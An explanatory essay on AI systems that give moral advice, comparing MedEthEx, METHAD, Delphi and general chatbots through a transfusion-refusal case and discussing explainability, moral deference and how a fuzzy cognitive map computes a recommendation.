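# Explainability, accuracy and moral de-skilling in AI systems that give moral advice

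## Systems that give moral advice, and what it means to explain them

An AI moral adviser is a computer system that suggests or assesses an answer to a moral question and leaves the decision to a person. Researchers have built small ones since the mid-2000s, mostly for hard cases in hospitals, and philosophers have proposed more ambitious ones. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, a great many people have taken their moral questions to general chatbots, which nobody designed mainly to give moral advice. These systems differ in how they reach an answer and in how far anyone can check that process. Checking it matters more for moral advice than for a weather forecast, which can be compared with the weather that follows. Moral advice has no comparable test, so people often have only the reasons to judge it by.

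### Four advisers and one patient

Suppose a woman has lost a lot of blood and a transfusion would almost certainly save her. She is a competent adult and understands that she will probably die without it, but she refuses because her religion forbids it. Her doctor wonders whether to accept the refusal or try to change her mind.

MedEthEx, a program from 2006, handles this type of dilemma and little else. It rests on the principles of biomedical ethics in a standard textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, including the three relevant here: respect the patient's autonomy, do no harm, and do good. For each of the two possible actions, someone enters how far it satisfies or violates each principle, on a scale from −2 to +2. The program then applies a rule that a learning algorithm extracted from example cases with an ethicist's answers. Under this rule, the doctor should try again if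 the patient's decision is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either do her some harm or deprive her of a large benefit. This patient's decision is fully autonomous, so the program returns "accept". If her brother were standing by the bed and answering for her, her decision would no longer count as fully autonomous, and because her life is at stake, the output would change to "try again". Anyone who can read the rule can see why the output would change. The doctor can also see that the output depends mostly on a judgment someone made before the program ran, about how autonomous the refusal was.

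METHAD is a small trained network whose nodes are labelled with medical facts and ethical concepts. It outputs a number for how strongly to favour treatment. If a patient's refusal is firm and informed, the number should be low, and the doctor can see which labelled nodes lowered it.

Other models are trained on crowd judgements. Delphi, the best-known example, learned from a very large collection of ordinary people's verdicts on short descriptions of behaviour. The doctor would type in a description such as "giving blood to a patient who refused it" and get back a brief verdict such as "it's wrong". The doctor would have no rule to read or labelled parts to inspect.

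A general chatbot answers in paragraphs. It will typically mention the right to refuse treatment, suggest checking that the patient has the capacity to decide and is free of pressure, and perhaps refer the doctor to the hospital's ethics committee. *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024) describes a similar test of Google's Gemini by the bioethicist Craig Klugman. He typed in simple invented cases, such as an unconscious patient with no known family, and then harder ones based loosely on real events. Gemini handled the simple cases well, gave less certain answers as the detail increased, and recommended an ethics consultation every time. The test was informal and Gemini has changed a great deal since, so the results are a weak guide to current chatbots. Giving reasons along with the answer is peculiar to this kind of adviser, but those reasons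 may not be what produced the answer.

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) distinguishes top-down, bottom-up and hybrid ways of building human morality into AI. Roughly, a top-down system starts from principles that people write into it, and a bottom-up system learns patterns from human judgements. Delphi is about as bottom-up as an adviser can be. MedEthEx is a hybrid because its duties come from a textbook and its rule for balancing them comes from cases.

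### An adviser that works from the user's own values

The moral views in all four of these advisers come from someone or something other than the user, whether a textbook, an ethicist, the crowd or the mix a chatbot picked up in training. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed using the user's own moral views instead. They argued that people regularly fall short of their own standards because they lack time, information or attention. For example, someone who cares about animals might simply pick the eggs with the greenest packaging. The proposed software would take in the user's moral criteria, gather the relevant facts, and rank the options by how well they meet those criteria. Users who could not state their principles would answer questions about what they find right in various situations, and the software would infer a set of rules from their answers.

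The model for this is the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who has all the non-moral facts, no personal stake and no distorting passions, and who judges consistently. Giubilini and Savulescu's version also has no stake or distorting passions and judges consistently, but its verdicts are not meant to hold for everyone. Its advice therefore always takes the form "*if* these are your principles, then you ought to do this." Giubilini and Savulescu think this condition protects the user's autonomy.

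They also expect the advice to be uncomfortable at times, and see this as a benefit. The system may advise a user who has adopted strict utilitarianism to give half their income to charity. The user might then decide to give a third instead, or conclude that they were never really a utilitarian. Philosophers call this back-and-forth between principles and particular judgements the search for reflective equilibrium.

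An adviser that serves any values would also serve a psychopath's, so Giubilini and Savulescu add "moral filters", basic limits that a panel of experts might set, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal. They grant that killing or stealing is occasionally right and that the adviser would be unreliable in those cases, but they consider such cases very rare. They are surely rare in everyday shopping, but the filter is harder to write for hospitals. Accepting the patient's refusal means letting her die, and whoever writes the filter has to decide in advance whether the filter covers this. Even when the adviser works as designed, its advice depends on whose values it is given. An adviser given the patient's faith would support her refusal, while one given a doctor's conviction that life comes first might recommend trying again to persuade her.

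In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection, from psychology. The proposal treats a person's values as a stable list to enter once and consult later, but the weight people give to a value shifts with context, experience and how the choice is framed. Liu and colleagues see this flexibility as part of how moral judgement works, so they don't want software to remove it. They also doubt the filters, because a rule against racial discrimination, for example, could conflict with a user's wish to favour minority-owned businesses.

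O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, list several ways software could learn what a user values: surveys, follow-up questions, inference from the behaviour of the user or of similar people, and the user's corrections to earlier advice. They also distinguish help given in advance, such as training someone to notice morally relevant features, from advice given on the spot about a particular case. When they wrote, no existing system could tailor its recommendations to a user's moral values in any fine-grained way. General chatbots have since made a rough version easy. Newsday describes a human resources executive in Kansas City, Scott Criqui, who uploaded a statement of his values and the results of his personality assessments to an AI system and now uses it to check big decisions. His approach is close to the 2017 proposal, but it lacks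 the ranking and the filters, and there is no guarantee that the answers are based on the values he uploaded.

### What counts as an explanation

Explainability means that a person can find out why a system gave its output. There are two different ways to achieve this, and treating them as the same causes much confusion.

One way to make such a system explainable is to build an interpretable model, whose workings a person can read and check. MedEthEx's rule and a small network with labelled nodes are both examples. The other way is to leave the model as it is and produce a post hoc explanation, an account of an output that a person or program generates afterwards. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes the usual technique, in which a second, simpler model approximates the first and shows which features seem to have mattered.

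A post hoc explanation only approximates how a system produced its output, and the approximation may be poor. One of Hildt's examples is a project that trained three image-recognition networks to grade dementia from brain scans. Each network put more than 82% of the test scans in the right category. The researchers then applied a popular post hoc method called LIME to each network to see which brain regions had driven the results, and the regions only partly overlapped. The networks may have relied on different regions, or LIME may have described one or more of the networks badly, and a doctor looking at the highlighted scans can't tell which. An explanation is called faithful if it names the factors that produced the output, and a post hoc explanation can be clear and plausible without being faithful. When a user asks a chatbot why it gave its advice, the reply is also a post hoc explanation.

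Explanations can also be global, covering the whole model, or local, covering a single output. MedEthEx's rule is global because it determines how the program will treat every case it can represent. An explanation such as "The output was 'try again' because the brother was answering for her" is local. Post hoc methods like LIME give only local explanations, so a user may have a reason for today's advice without knowing what the system would return if the patient were seventeen.

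A model is a black box when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Hildt, following Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three sources of this opacity: a company may keep the workings secret, the user may lack the training to understand them, or the model may be too complex. A commercial chatbot is usually opaque to its users for all three reasons. Publishing its code would remove the secrecy, but the model would be just as complex.

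Accuracy is the share of cases in which a system's answer matches a chosen standard. The standard for the brain scans was a set of diagnostic labels, but somebody has to choose one for the transfusion. An ethics committee would very probably accept the refusal, while a sample of the public might be divided, so the same advice could be correct by one standard and doubtful by the other. An accuracy figure for a moral adviser therefore means little unless readers know whose judgement set the standard.

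Finally, automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a doctor might see the brother doing all the talking but still accept the refusal because the screen shows "accept". People can also wrongly disregard a system's suggestions. In Copenhagen, researchers gave emergency dispatchers a system that monitored calls and alerted them when it detected a likely cardiac arrest. On its own, the system identified more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and did so faster. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received the alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those who worked without them. The alerts included no reasons, and Hildt thinks this may be part of why dispatchers tended to disregard them. No study has tested that, and the system's many false alarms could also explain it.

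### Who asks

About half of US adults now use AI chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). It is much harder to tell how many of them want moral advice, because most surveys ask about related uses instead. One in ten told Pew Research Center that they use chatbots for emotional support. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports on a May survey in which 27% of adult internet users in the US said they had used AI in the previous six months for social, emotional or personal purposes, including entertainment. Of that group, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, or about one in seven adult internet users, and 26% had used it to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs.

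British figures look similar. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% used them for personal and emotional support, including help with important decisions. A quarter used them at least occasionally for deep conversation (the questionnaire's examples were religion and morality).

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot and found that about 6% sought guidance on what the user should do. The study sorted these into nine topics, including ethics. Health, career, relationships and money made up 76% of the guidance conversations, so ethics made up at most about 1.5% of all conversations. That surely undercounts moral questions, because the study filed each conversation under its most prominent topic.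 A question about whether to tell a friend about a partner's affair, for example, would most likely be filed under relationships.

Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026, *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*) directly asked 695 Americans across two studies how often they seek moral advice from a chatbot. People who were more religious were more open to it. The main reason seems to be that they seek moral guidance from more sources in general.

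There seems to be no comparable count for clinicians. Ethicists Kusterbeck interviewed in 2024 worried that doctors would ask a chatbot instead of requesting an ethics consultation, partly because, as Klugman put it, an algorithm is easier to ignore than a colleague who has written a note in the patient's chart. The worry is reasonable and comes from people who know hospitals well, but it doesn't show how often doctors do this.

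### Three claims to test

Much of the argument over these systems concerns three claims. The first is that trust requires understanding, so the doctor should not act on "accept the refusal" unless she understands why it is the right answer, however good the adviser's record. The second is that explainability involves a trade-off, because a system simple enough for her to check will give worse or less fair answers than one she can't inspect. The third is that reliance weakens judgement, an effect called moral de-skilling. A doctor who consults the adviser for every refusal may, after some years, no longer notice the brother at the bedside.

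## Why trust in moral advice may require understanding its reasons

Most people take an umbrella when a forecaster predicts rain, without asking how she knows. But if a friend says that eating meat is wrong, few people become vegetarian on her word alone, even if they think she has good judgement, because they want to know why it's wrong. Philosophers use "moral testimony" to mean a moral claim that one person passes to another, and "moral deference" to mean adopting the claim just because the other person holds it. Many philosophers find deference odd in a way that trusting a forecast isn't, though they disagree about how bad it is. *A plea for moral deference* lists "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy" among their words for it.

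Hills (2013) points out in *Moral Testimony* that nobody objects to trusting a friend about whether animals can suffer, or to taking moral advice and thinking critically about it. The puzzle arises only when the listener accepts a moral verdict that the friend gives without reasons. If the friend is right and reliable, the listener seems to have gained some knowledge, so it is hard to see what could be wrong with accepting the verdict.

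Anyone who follows an AI adviser that gives no reasons is in much the same position. The argument against doing so has four premises:

1. A bare moral verdict can tell people what is right, but it can't give them an understanding of why.
2. People should decide moral questions from an understanding of the reasons.
3. An adviser's good record does not make up for a lack of understanding.
4. A black box can give its users only bare verdicts.

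If all four claims are true, people should not decide moral questions by trusting a black box, however good its record. Each claim is open to challenge.

### What a bare verdict leaves out

Hills defines moral understanding by six abilities. Suppose the verdict is that a doctor should accept her patient's refusal of blood, and the reason is that the patient is a competent adult who chose freely, knowing she would probably die. A doctor who understands this can follow someone else's explanation of the verdict and give one in her own words. She can work out the verdict from the reason, and supply the reason when given the verdict. She can also do both in similar cases, so she would see why a refusal from the patient's brother is different.

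A doctor who has only read "accept" on a screen may know what to do without having any of these abilities. Hills compares them to know-how. In her view, people usually acquire moral understanding through practice rather than by hearing verdicts, just as they don't learn to swim by hearing a description.

One objection is that testimony often includes the reason. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, notes that a friend can say an act is wrong because it is cruel, and the listener then learns both that it is wrong and why. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* likewise argues that testimony can produce understanding when the exchange is cooperative rather than deferential. Both points are fair, but they concern testimony that comes with reasons or discussion, so they do not refute the premise about bare verdicts.

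Another of Sliwa's points does challenge this view. She thinks recognising unfairness or sexism is partly a skill, like reading X-rays, which trainees improve by relying on a more experienced colleague in difficult cases. Someone who keeps trusting a friend's judgement about which remarks are sexist may eventually start to recognise them on their own. By the same reasoning, a long series of correct verdicts might teach a user something even if no single verdict came with an explanation. But the user would have to compare cases and look for the pattern, which a busy doctor might not do.

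### Whether acting well takes understanding

Hills gives two reasons why moral understanding matters. It helps people judge new situations correctly, and it gives their actions moral worth, which an action has when it is right and the person does it for the reasons that make it right. She starts from Kant's comparison of two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and adds a third who does so only because someone else said it was right. This shopkeeper may mean well, but Hills thinks the action still lacks moral worth because the shopkeeper is responding to what someone said rather than to the reasons for honesty.

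Even so, Hills accepts that some people would do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told. She discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should believe the women who tell him that certain men are sexist, even when he can't see why. Hills thinks deference is usually less than ideal but sometimes acceptable. The premise that people should decide from understanding is therefore weaker than it looks, because its best-known defender treats it as an ideal that people can have good reason to set aside. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) similarly argues that relying on testimony may be less than ideal, but that this doesn't show people would do better to ignore it.

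Sliwa goes further and denies that moral testimony poses any special problem. In one of her examples, an engaged couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards the wedding. They know they have a financial interest in the answer, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. There is nothing disturbing about this, and if they kept deliberating after hearing the friend's answer, they might talk themselves into the answer they wanted.

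Sliwa argues that the disturbing cases can be explained without appealing to anything special about morality. In one, a man on a lakeshore phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child. Sliwa thinks the man is at fault for needing to ask, but that since he does need to, it is good that he calls. In another, a meat-eater trusts one friend's view on eating meat. Her mistake is to rely on one person when thoughtful people disagree and another equally sensible friend might have said the opposite. A buyer who trusted one art expert about a disputed Monet would make the same mistake, even though that question isn't a moral one.

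This last explanation limits how far Sliwa's defence of deference supports relying on AI advisers. Many of the questions people would most like help with, such as abortion, assisted dying or eating meat, are controversial in this way. Her defence of deference in the wedding case therefore doesn't extend to accepting one chatbot's verdict on eating meat.

In *Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch defends deference on different grounds. He argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong. If an expert is more likely to be right, deferring can be admirable and even obligatory. Enoch still thinks deference is fishy, and attributes this to the emotions that usually accompany moral judgement. Roughly, a good person cares about the patient in front of them, and not just about doing whatever turns out to be right. He also thinks people are uneasy about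 any opaque evidence in moral matters, which would include a black box's output.

Understanding may not be what deferrers lack. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) describes Ursula, who reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it but is bad at explaining herself. She fails most of Hills's tests, yet she seems admirable. Howell also describes Urkel, who knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions, so he looks up the basic judgements and derives everything else from them. He can explain nearly anything, yet he still seems to be missing something important. In a later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa keeps the term "understanding" but defines it more broadly, as the ability to know right from wrong. She argues that Hills's list of abilities does not account for what people learn from first-hand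 experience.

Howell answers that moral beliefs people get by deferring to others are cut off from their moral character. Someone can accept on another person's word that giving to the needy is right and still feel no wish to give. Hills replies that this can also happen to people who reach the belief themselves, and that a true belief might be a first step towards the right feelings. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, argues that a moderate suspicion of moral testimony is correct but that all the major explanations for it, including Hills's and Howell's, fail.

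### An adviser that is always right

Howell's paper takes its title from an imaginary phone app called Google Morals. Users type in a moral question and get the correct answer, with no explanation. His character Gary wants to do the right thing but doesn't trust his own judgement, so he consults the app on every moral issue and follows its answers. Because the app is always correct, if something is still wrong with relying on it, unreliability can't be the reason.

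Suppose the doctor uses the app to decide about the transfusion and it returns "accept". On Hills's view, she treats her patient correctly, but her action has less moral worth than it would if she understood the reasons. She also can't explain the decision to the patient's brother. And the app answers only the questions she thinks to ask, so it won't help if she fails to notice a moral problem in the next case.

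Sliwa and Enoch would ask what happens to the patients if she doesn't use the app. If her own judgement is correct in 80 out of 100 hard cases, she would wrong 20 patients by refusing to consult it, and "I wanted to understand my decisions" would be a poor justification to give them. With an adviser this good, the defenders of deference seem right about what she should do. Howell mostly agrees, since he finds no fault in the act of deferring. He faults Gary, whose behaviour he thinks shows a general wish to be moral but no honesty or generosity of his own.

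*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a simpler explanation of why moral deference seems odd. It suggests that deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself is suspicious on any subject. If so, deferring to an infallible app should seem fine, because the app is much better placed than its users. Howell reports that it doesn't seem fine to him and many others. This counts against the explanation, although people may also find it hard to imagine an app that is always right.

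Deference can also be more or less troubling depending on what the user defers about. Howell sees no general problem with deferring on facts, such as how much an animal can suffer. He is a little more troubled by someone who asks a priest to work out what the person's own values imply, and more troubled still if the person doesn't know which values the priest is using. He considers it worst to adopt a basic value on someone else's word. Giubilini and Savulescu's proposed adviser ranks options by the user's own principles, so it would mostly involve the milder kind of deference. Users of a general chatbot often can't tell which kind they are engaged in.

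### What a good record can justify

No real adviser is always right, so a user needs a reason to think a particular one is reliable. Sarah McGrath, whose argument Sliwa quotes, doubts that such reasons are easy to find in ethics. To check a moral adviser's record, people have to use their own moral judgement, which they hoped the adviser would improve on.

Sliwa responds that people have no independent check on their own moral judgement either, so the lack of one can't be a reason to prefer their own judgement. People also trust each other about mathematics, though they can check mathematical reasoning only with more mathematical reasoning. Howell suggests testing an adviser on questions one is already confident about and then trusting it on harder ones. This works reasonably well with friends but is riskier with software, which can do well on familiar cases and then fail on an unusual one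 in a way no sensible person would.

Suppose, though, that an adviser does have a good record. In a 2021 paper on medical AI, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued that users can be justified in believing an algorithm's results without seeing inside it, as long as it is reliable. They call this position computational reliabilism. It is similar to Alex London's case for valuing accuracy over explanation in medicine.

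Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that being justified in believing something is different from being justified in acting on it. A reliable black box might justify a doctor in believing that her patient has cancer, but whether she should give chemotherapy depends on moral considerations that the diagnosis doesn't settle. Durán and Jongsma accept this limit on their claim.

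The reply needs some adjustment for moral advisers, because advice such as "accept the refusal" already answers the moral question that a diagnosis leaves open. If a doctor were justified in believing that accepting the refusal is right, it is hard to see what further moral justification she would need. Someone who thinks reliability is enough could therefore say that the gap Véliz and colleagues describe disappears when the output is itself a moral verdict.

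Their other objections apply better to moral advice. A black box that recommends chemotherapy may have built-in assumptions about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. If the doctor and patient can't see those assumptions, they can't tell whether the patient shares them, and Véliz and colleagues think this may undermine the patient's autonomy and informed consent. A good record doesn't solve this problem, because a moral adviser could agree with an ethics panel 95% of the time and still be wrong for a patient whose priorities differ from the panel's.

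A reliable system can also become unreliable when circumstances change. In another of their examples, an algorithm learns to diagnose more severe cancer in people from an area with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, but the algorithm still treats the area as dangerous, and some patients have unnecessary surgery. The mistake is hard to spot because nobody sees what would have happened without the operation. Mistakes in moral advice can be hard to spot for a similar reason. If a doctor wrongly overrides a patient's refusal of treatment and she survives, her survival can make the decision look right.

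The philosopher Robert Sparrow would reject moral advice from even a well-tested machine. The ethicist Nikolaj Møller describes his argument in Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* (2022). Sparrow holds that people should follow moral advice only from someone with moral authority, which requires wisdom and compassion, and that people recognise these qualities through faces, voices and bodies. Møller answers that readers often judge an author to be wise from a book alone. He also imagines a shy man who has no moral authority in his community but whose family rightly trust his excellent judgement. On this view, good judgement is what matters, and testing can help establish whether a machine has it. Møller's answer seems right about authority, but it leads back to the problem of how to test.

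### Justifiable without being transparent

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that even if users need reasons, they may not need to know how the system works. They separate motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which make the act right or wrong. In their example, John donates blood because he suspects he has an infectious disease and knows the blood service will test for it. This explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have seen his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

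A system is transparent if people can find out what produced its output. Babic and colleagues call a system justifiable if people can give good enough ethical reasons for the benefits and harms of using it. They argue that a reliable and justifiable system deserves trust even when nobody can explain its workings. People already trust paracetamol this way. Scientists don't fully understand how it relieves pain, but it has been through trials, and regulators and doctors endorse it. Similarly, appeal judges examine a trial judge's stated reasons without trying to discover the private motives behind the ruling.

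Transparency isn't enough for trust either. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, readable algorithm that ranks patients for kidney transplants by sensible criteria, but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone who read the rule would trust the algorithm less. Babic and colleagues also imagine a queue of 100 patients in which the algorithm puts 50 unhealthy White patients in their fifties ahead of 50 healthy Black patients in their twenties. A technical account of how the algorithm produced this order would be little use to Tom, a Black patient in 57th place. He needs to know whether the order has any acceptable reason, and it is hard to think of one.

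This undermines the premise that a black box can give its users only bare verdicts. A chatbot can argue for accepting the refusal, and the doctor can assess that argument on its merits, whether or not it reflects the model's internal process. If she finds it convincing and can apply it to other patients, she has the understanding Hills describes, even though a black box helped her reach it.

Babic and colleagues would be wary of this use of their idea because they think people should do the justifying, and they are sceptical about automating it. Officials can look at the overall pattern in a kidney queue and debate whether it is fair, but a single dilemma has no such pattern, so justifying the verdict means doing the moral reasoning that the doctor wanted help with.

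How a recommendation was produced can matter even when good reasons support it. Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, describe an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to finish in time for golf, then searches online for respectable medical reasons to give the patient. Even if those reasons are good, the patient would want to know about the golf, because it shows how far to trust his next recommendation. Byrnes and Robinson use the example to argue against a proposed hybrid system in which one program makes a recommendation and a chatbot explains it. The chatbot could give reasons why some people might favour the recommendation, but it could not explain why the first program made it.

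They also doubt that interpretable models are much better. Their main example is a real case involving a 17-year-old boy who had been HIV-positive since birth. During an unrelated hospital stay, he became worn out by treatment and refused his antiretroviral drugs. The nurses were distressed at the thought of either letting him stop or forcing him to continue. A hospital ethicist agreed that staff may sometimes give a life-saving drug despite a patient's refusal, especially if a single dose is enough. But this boy would have to be given his drugs by force twice a day, indefinitely, and the long-term benefit depended on his cooperation. After that conversation, the nurses understood how his case differed from those where staff may override a refusal, and could explain the difference to his family.

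An interpretable program might have shown that autonomy outweighed health in this case. Byrnes and Robinson compare this to saying that a football team won because it scored more points. It restates the verdict without explaining why autonomy mattered more than health.

They are right that a list of weights is a thin explanation, but their claim that no transparent model can do better seems too strong. The ethicist's explanation rested on particular facts about the treatment: how often and for how long the boy would need the drug, and whether it could work without his help. A readable rule that included those facts would show staff much of what the ethicist told them. How much a model explains depends on what its designers put into it, and a model that contains only "autonomy" and "health" won't explain much.

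### The authority dilemma

Byrnes and Robinson raise a separate problem about how much power a hospital should give an AI adviser. Staff consult it because they are unsure, but a bare recommendation gives them no new insight into the case. If staff are free to overrule the adviser, Byrnes and Robinson expect them to follow its recommendation only when it matches what they were already inclined to do, so entering all the details would be a waste of time.

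Now suppose staff have to follow the program's recommendations. Sooner or later it will recommend something wrong, perhaps because its training cases had a gap or because a nurse mistyped something. It might recommend forcing the drugs on the 17-year-old twice a day. If nobody has the power to refuse, nothing stops the mistake from reaching the patient, and people are less likely to recognise it as a mistake because following the program is now standard practice. The hospital could have a human ethicist check each recommendation, but the ethicist would have to review each case from scratch, and the program's main attraction was saving the cost of an ethicist.

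Binding advice poses a serious problem, but the case against optional advice is weaker because people can give advice some weight without treating it as an order. Suppose the doctor is 80% confident that she should try again to persuade her patient, and an adviser that is right 90% of the time says "accept". Before the advice, she thought the odds were 4 to 1 against accepting. The adviser is nine times as likely to say "accept" when that is correct as when it isn't, so the odds become 9 to 4 in favour, or about 69%. She has changed her mind but is far from certain, and she was always free to ignore the adviser.

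The calculation assumes that the adviser is equally reliable whichever answer is correct, and that its mistakes are independent of the doctor's. It also requires the 90% figure, which is hard to get in ethics. Even if that figure is sound, the doctor can't tell whether this case is among the 10% the adviser gets wrong. Knowing the adviser's reasons would help her judge. If the adviser said "accept, because she has refused blood consistently for years", and the doctor knew that the patient had converted last month under pressure from her brother, the doctor would know to disregard the advice.

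Hospital staff can usually overrule human ethicists too, and nobody concludes that ethicists are pointless. Byrnes and Robinson answer that an ethicist can respond to objections and gives reasons that staff have to address if they want to disagree. An ethicist can also learn things about the patient that don't fit into a program's input form. This answer works well for the programs Byrnes and Robinson mainly have in mind, which learn from labelled cases and return a recommendation. It is less convincing for a chatbot that can ask about the brother and respond when the doctor disagrees, so the dilemma is worst for advisers that can't hold a conversation.

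### What trust needs from an explanation

People want explanations of moral advice to reveal errors, let users compare the advice with their own values, and help them understand the reasons for it. Trust depends on some of these more than others.

The most practical reason to want explanations is that they help people find errors. Speith (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, argues that explanations can help developers find and fix defects in a system's moral capacities, and make it easier to decide who is responsible for a bad outcome. To do this, an explanation has to reflect how the system actually reached its advice. A persuasive argument for a kidney ranking would not reveal the rule about red sports cars. In areas with a clear record of success, such as testing a painkiller, that record can justify much of the trust without an explanation. Moral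 advisers rarely have a record that everyone accepts, so trust in them depends more on being able to look for errors.

People can compare moral advice with their own values without knowing how the model that gave it works. A patient only needs to know which priorities a recommendation depends on to see that it puts a longer life ahead of her religion, and a short, honest statement of them would be enough. A track record can't replace that statement, because it measures how often the model's advice agrees with somebody else's judgement. Trust requires at least this much explanation whenever the right answer depends partly on what the person affected cares about.

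Understanding is the most demanding of the three, and people can reasonably trust an adviser without it, as the engaged couple trust their friend. Someone who lacks it may still do the right thing, though perhaps with less moral credit. The doctor needs it more than the couple do, because she has to explain the decision to the patient, the family and her colleagues, and none of them will be satisfied to hear only that the program recommended it. She also needs it for patients whose problems she never thinks to put to an adviser.

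## How an inspectable ethics adviser works: the METHAD algorithm

METHAD is small enough that a reader can trace how a doctor's answers lead to a recommendation, which makes it a good example of what a readable moral adviser can offer. A team at the Technical University of Munich built it as a pilot. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) presents it as a proof of concept and rules out unsupervised use for the foreseeable future. METHAD covers a wider range of cases than MedEthEx, including abortion, consent in minors, advance directives and requests for treatment that is unlikely to work. But it can only advise on whether a treatment should go ahead or continue, which leaves out much of what people ask hospital ethicists.

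The team considered two better-known designs, written rules and a deep neural network. Written rules like MedEthEx's are easy to read, but they treat statements as either true or false, and the factors in a hospital case interact in so many ways that the list of rules would become very long. A deep neural network handles matters of degree better, but it needs far more examples than anyone has collected in clinical ethics, and its inner units have no labels to show what they represent.

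METHAD falls between these two. It is a fuzzy cognitive map, a design that Bart Kosko introduced in 1986. The map is a diagram of concepts joined by arrows, and each arrow has a number for how strongly one concept raises or lowers another. "Fuzzy" means that a concept can apply to some degree instead of being either true or false.

### Twenty answers about one patient

Suppose the doctor whose patient refuses a blood transfusion uses METHAD. She enters up to twenty values, alone or with the patient. The first few describe the patient's current health. The next group concerns benefit: how much the transfusion would lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, how likely each gain is, and what would happen without it. The last answer matters because an extra month may matter much more to one patient than to another. A slider records whether the patient cares more about length or quality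 of life.

The doctor then enters how far the treatment might shorten the patient's life or reduce its quality, how likely that harm is, and how willing the patient is to risk it.

The last group concerns autonomy. Hospitals usually treat a patient's capacity to decide as yes-or-no, but METHAD offers four grades, from "not capable" to "fully capable". The doctor also enters whether the patient is an adult. If she can't decide for herself, the doctor enters whether an advance directive exists and how closely it fits the present decision, or how well a surrogate, such as her brother, knows her wishes. The designers meant the recommendation to depend on benefits and harms alone when nobody knows what she would want.

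Meier and colleagues chose these questions by looking at what ethics committees usually discuss. Busy staff would not fill in a much longer form, but the advice would be too general to help if there were many fewer questions. A missing question can also distort the advice. If the form had no place for a loss in quality of life, the network would learn to favour any treatment that the patient accepted and that extended life by enough, even if it caused excruciating pain. The form does have one large gap. The team left out justice, the textbook's fourth principle, so METHAD ignores cost and the needs of other patients.

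Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that many of the numbers are subjective, so two users could describe the same patient differently and get different advice. MedEthEx has the same problem. Making the program readable can't remove it, but does let two doctors who get different recommendations compare their twenty answers and find the one they disagree about.

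### From the answers to a recommendation

The network has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes represent facts about the case, such as whether the patient is an adult. Others represent beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, or intermediate ideas such as following the patient's preference. One node represents the recommendation. Separate nodes for the 20 answers, three principles and recommendation would total 24, even without the intermediate ideas, so some answers must share a node.

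Every connection has a positive or negative weight. Capacity to decide has a positive connection to autonomy, because greater capacity means greater autonomy. A loss in quality of life has a negative connection to non-maleficence, because a treatment that makes life worse does harm.

The program works in steps. At each step, it takes every node in turn, multiplies the value of each node that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. *Fuzzy Cognitive Map Applications in Medicine over the Last Two Decades* (2024) gives the standard rule for this type of network:

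aᵢ(t + 1) = T( Σⱼ wⱼᵢ × aⱼ(t) )

Here aᵢ(t) is the value of node i at step t, wⱼᵢ is the weight of the connection from node j to node i, and Σⱼ means adding up over all the nodes that feed into i. T is the function that does the converting:

T(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αx))

The number α sets how steep the function is. With α = 1, totals of −2, 0, 2 and 4 become 0.12, 0.5, 0.88 and 0.98 respectively. The graph is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. A small change in the total therefore makes a noticeable difference when the considerations are evenly balanced, but another reason on the same side changes very little when they already point strongly one way.

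A fact about the patient may affect autonomy first, then the node for following her preference, and only then the recommendation, so the program repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. Some fuzzy cognitive maps never settle, so designers have to check for this. The final value of the output node is the recommendation, where 0 means strongly against the treatment and 1 means strongly in favour.

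### A small example with invented numbers

A much simpler network might have only two nodes feeding into the recommendation, with α = 1. Medical benefit has a weight of +2 and a value of 0.95, because the transfusion would almost certainly save the patient's life. Autonomy has a weight of −1.5 and a value of 0.79. Its weight is negative because she is refusing treatment, so the more autonomous her decision is, the more it counts against treatment.

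The total is 2 × 0.95 − 1.5 × 0.79 = 0.715, and T(0.715) is about 0.67. METHAD's designers count any value of 0.5 or more as approval, so the advice is to treat her against her will.

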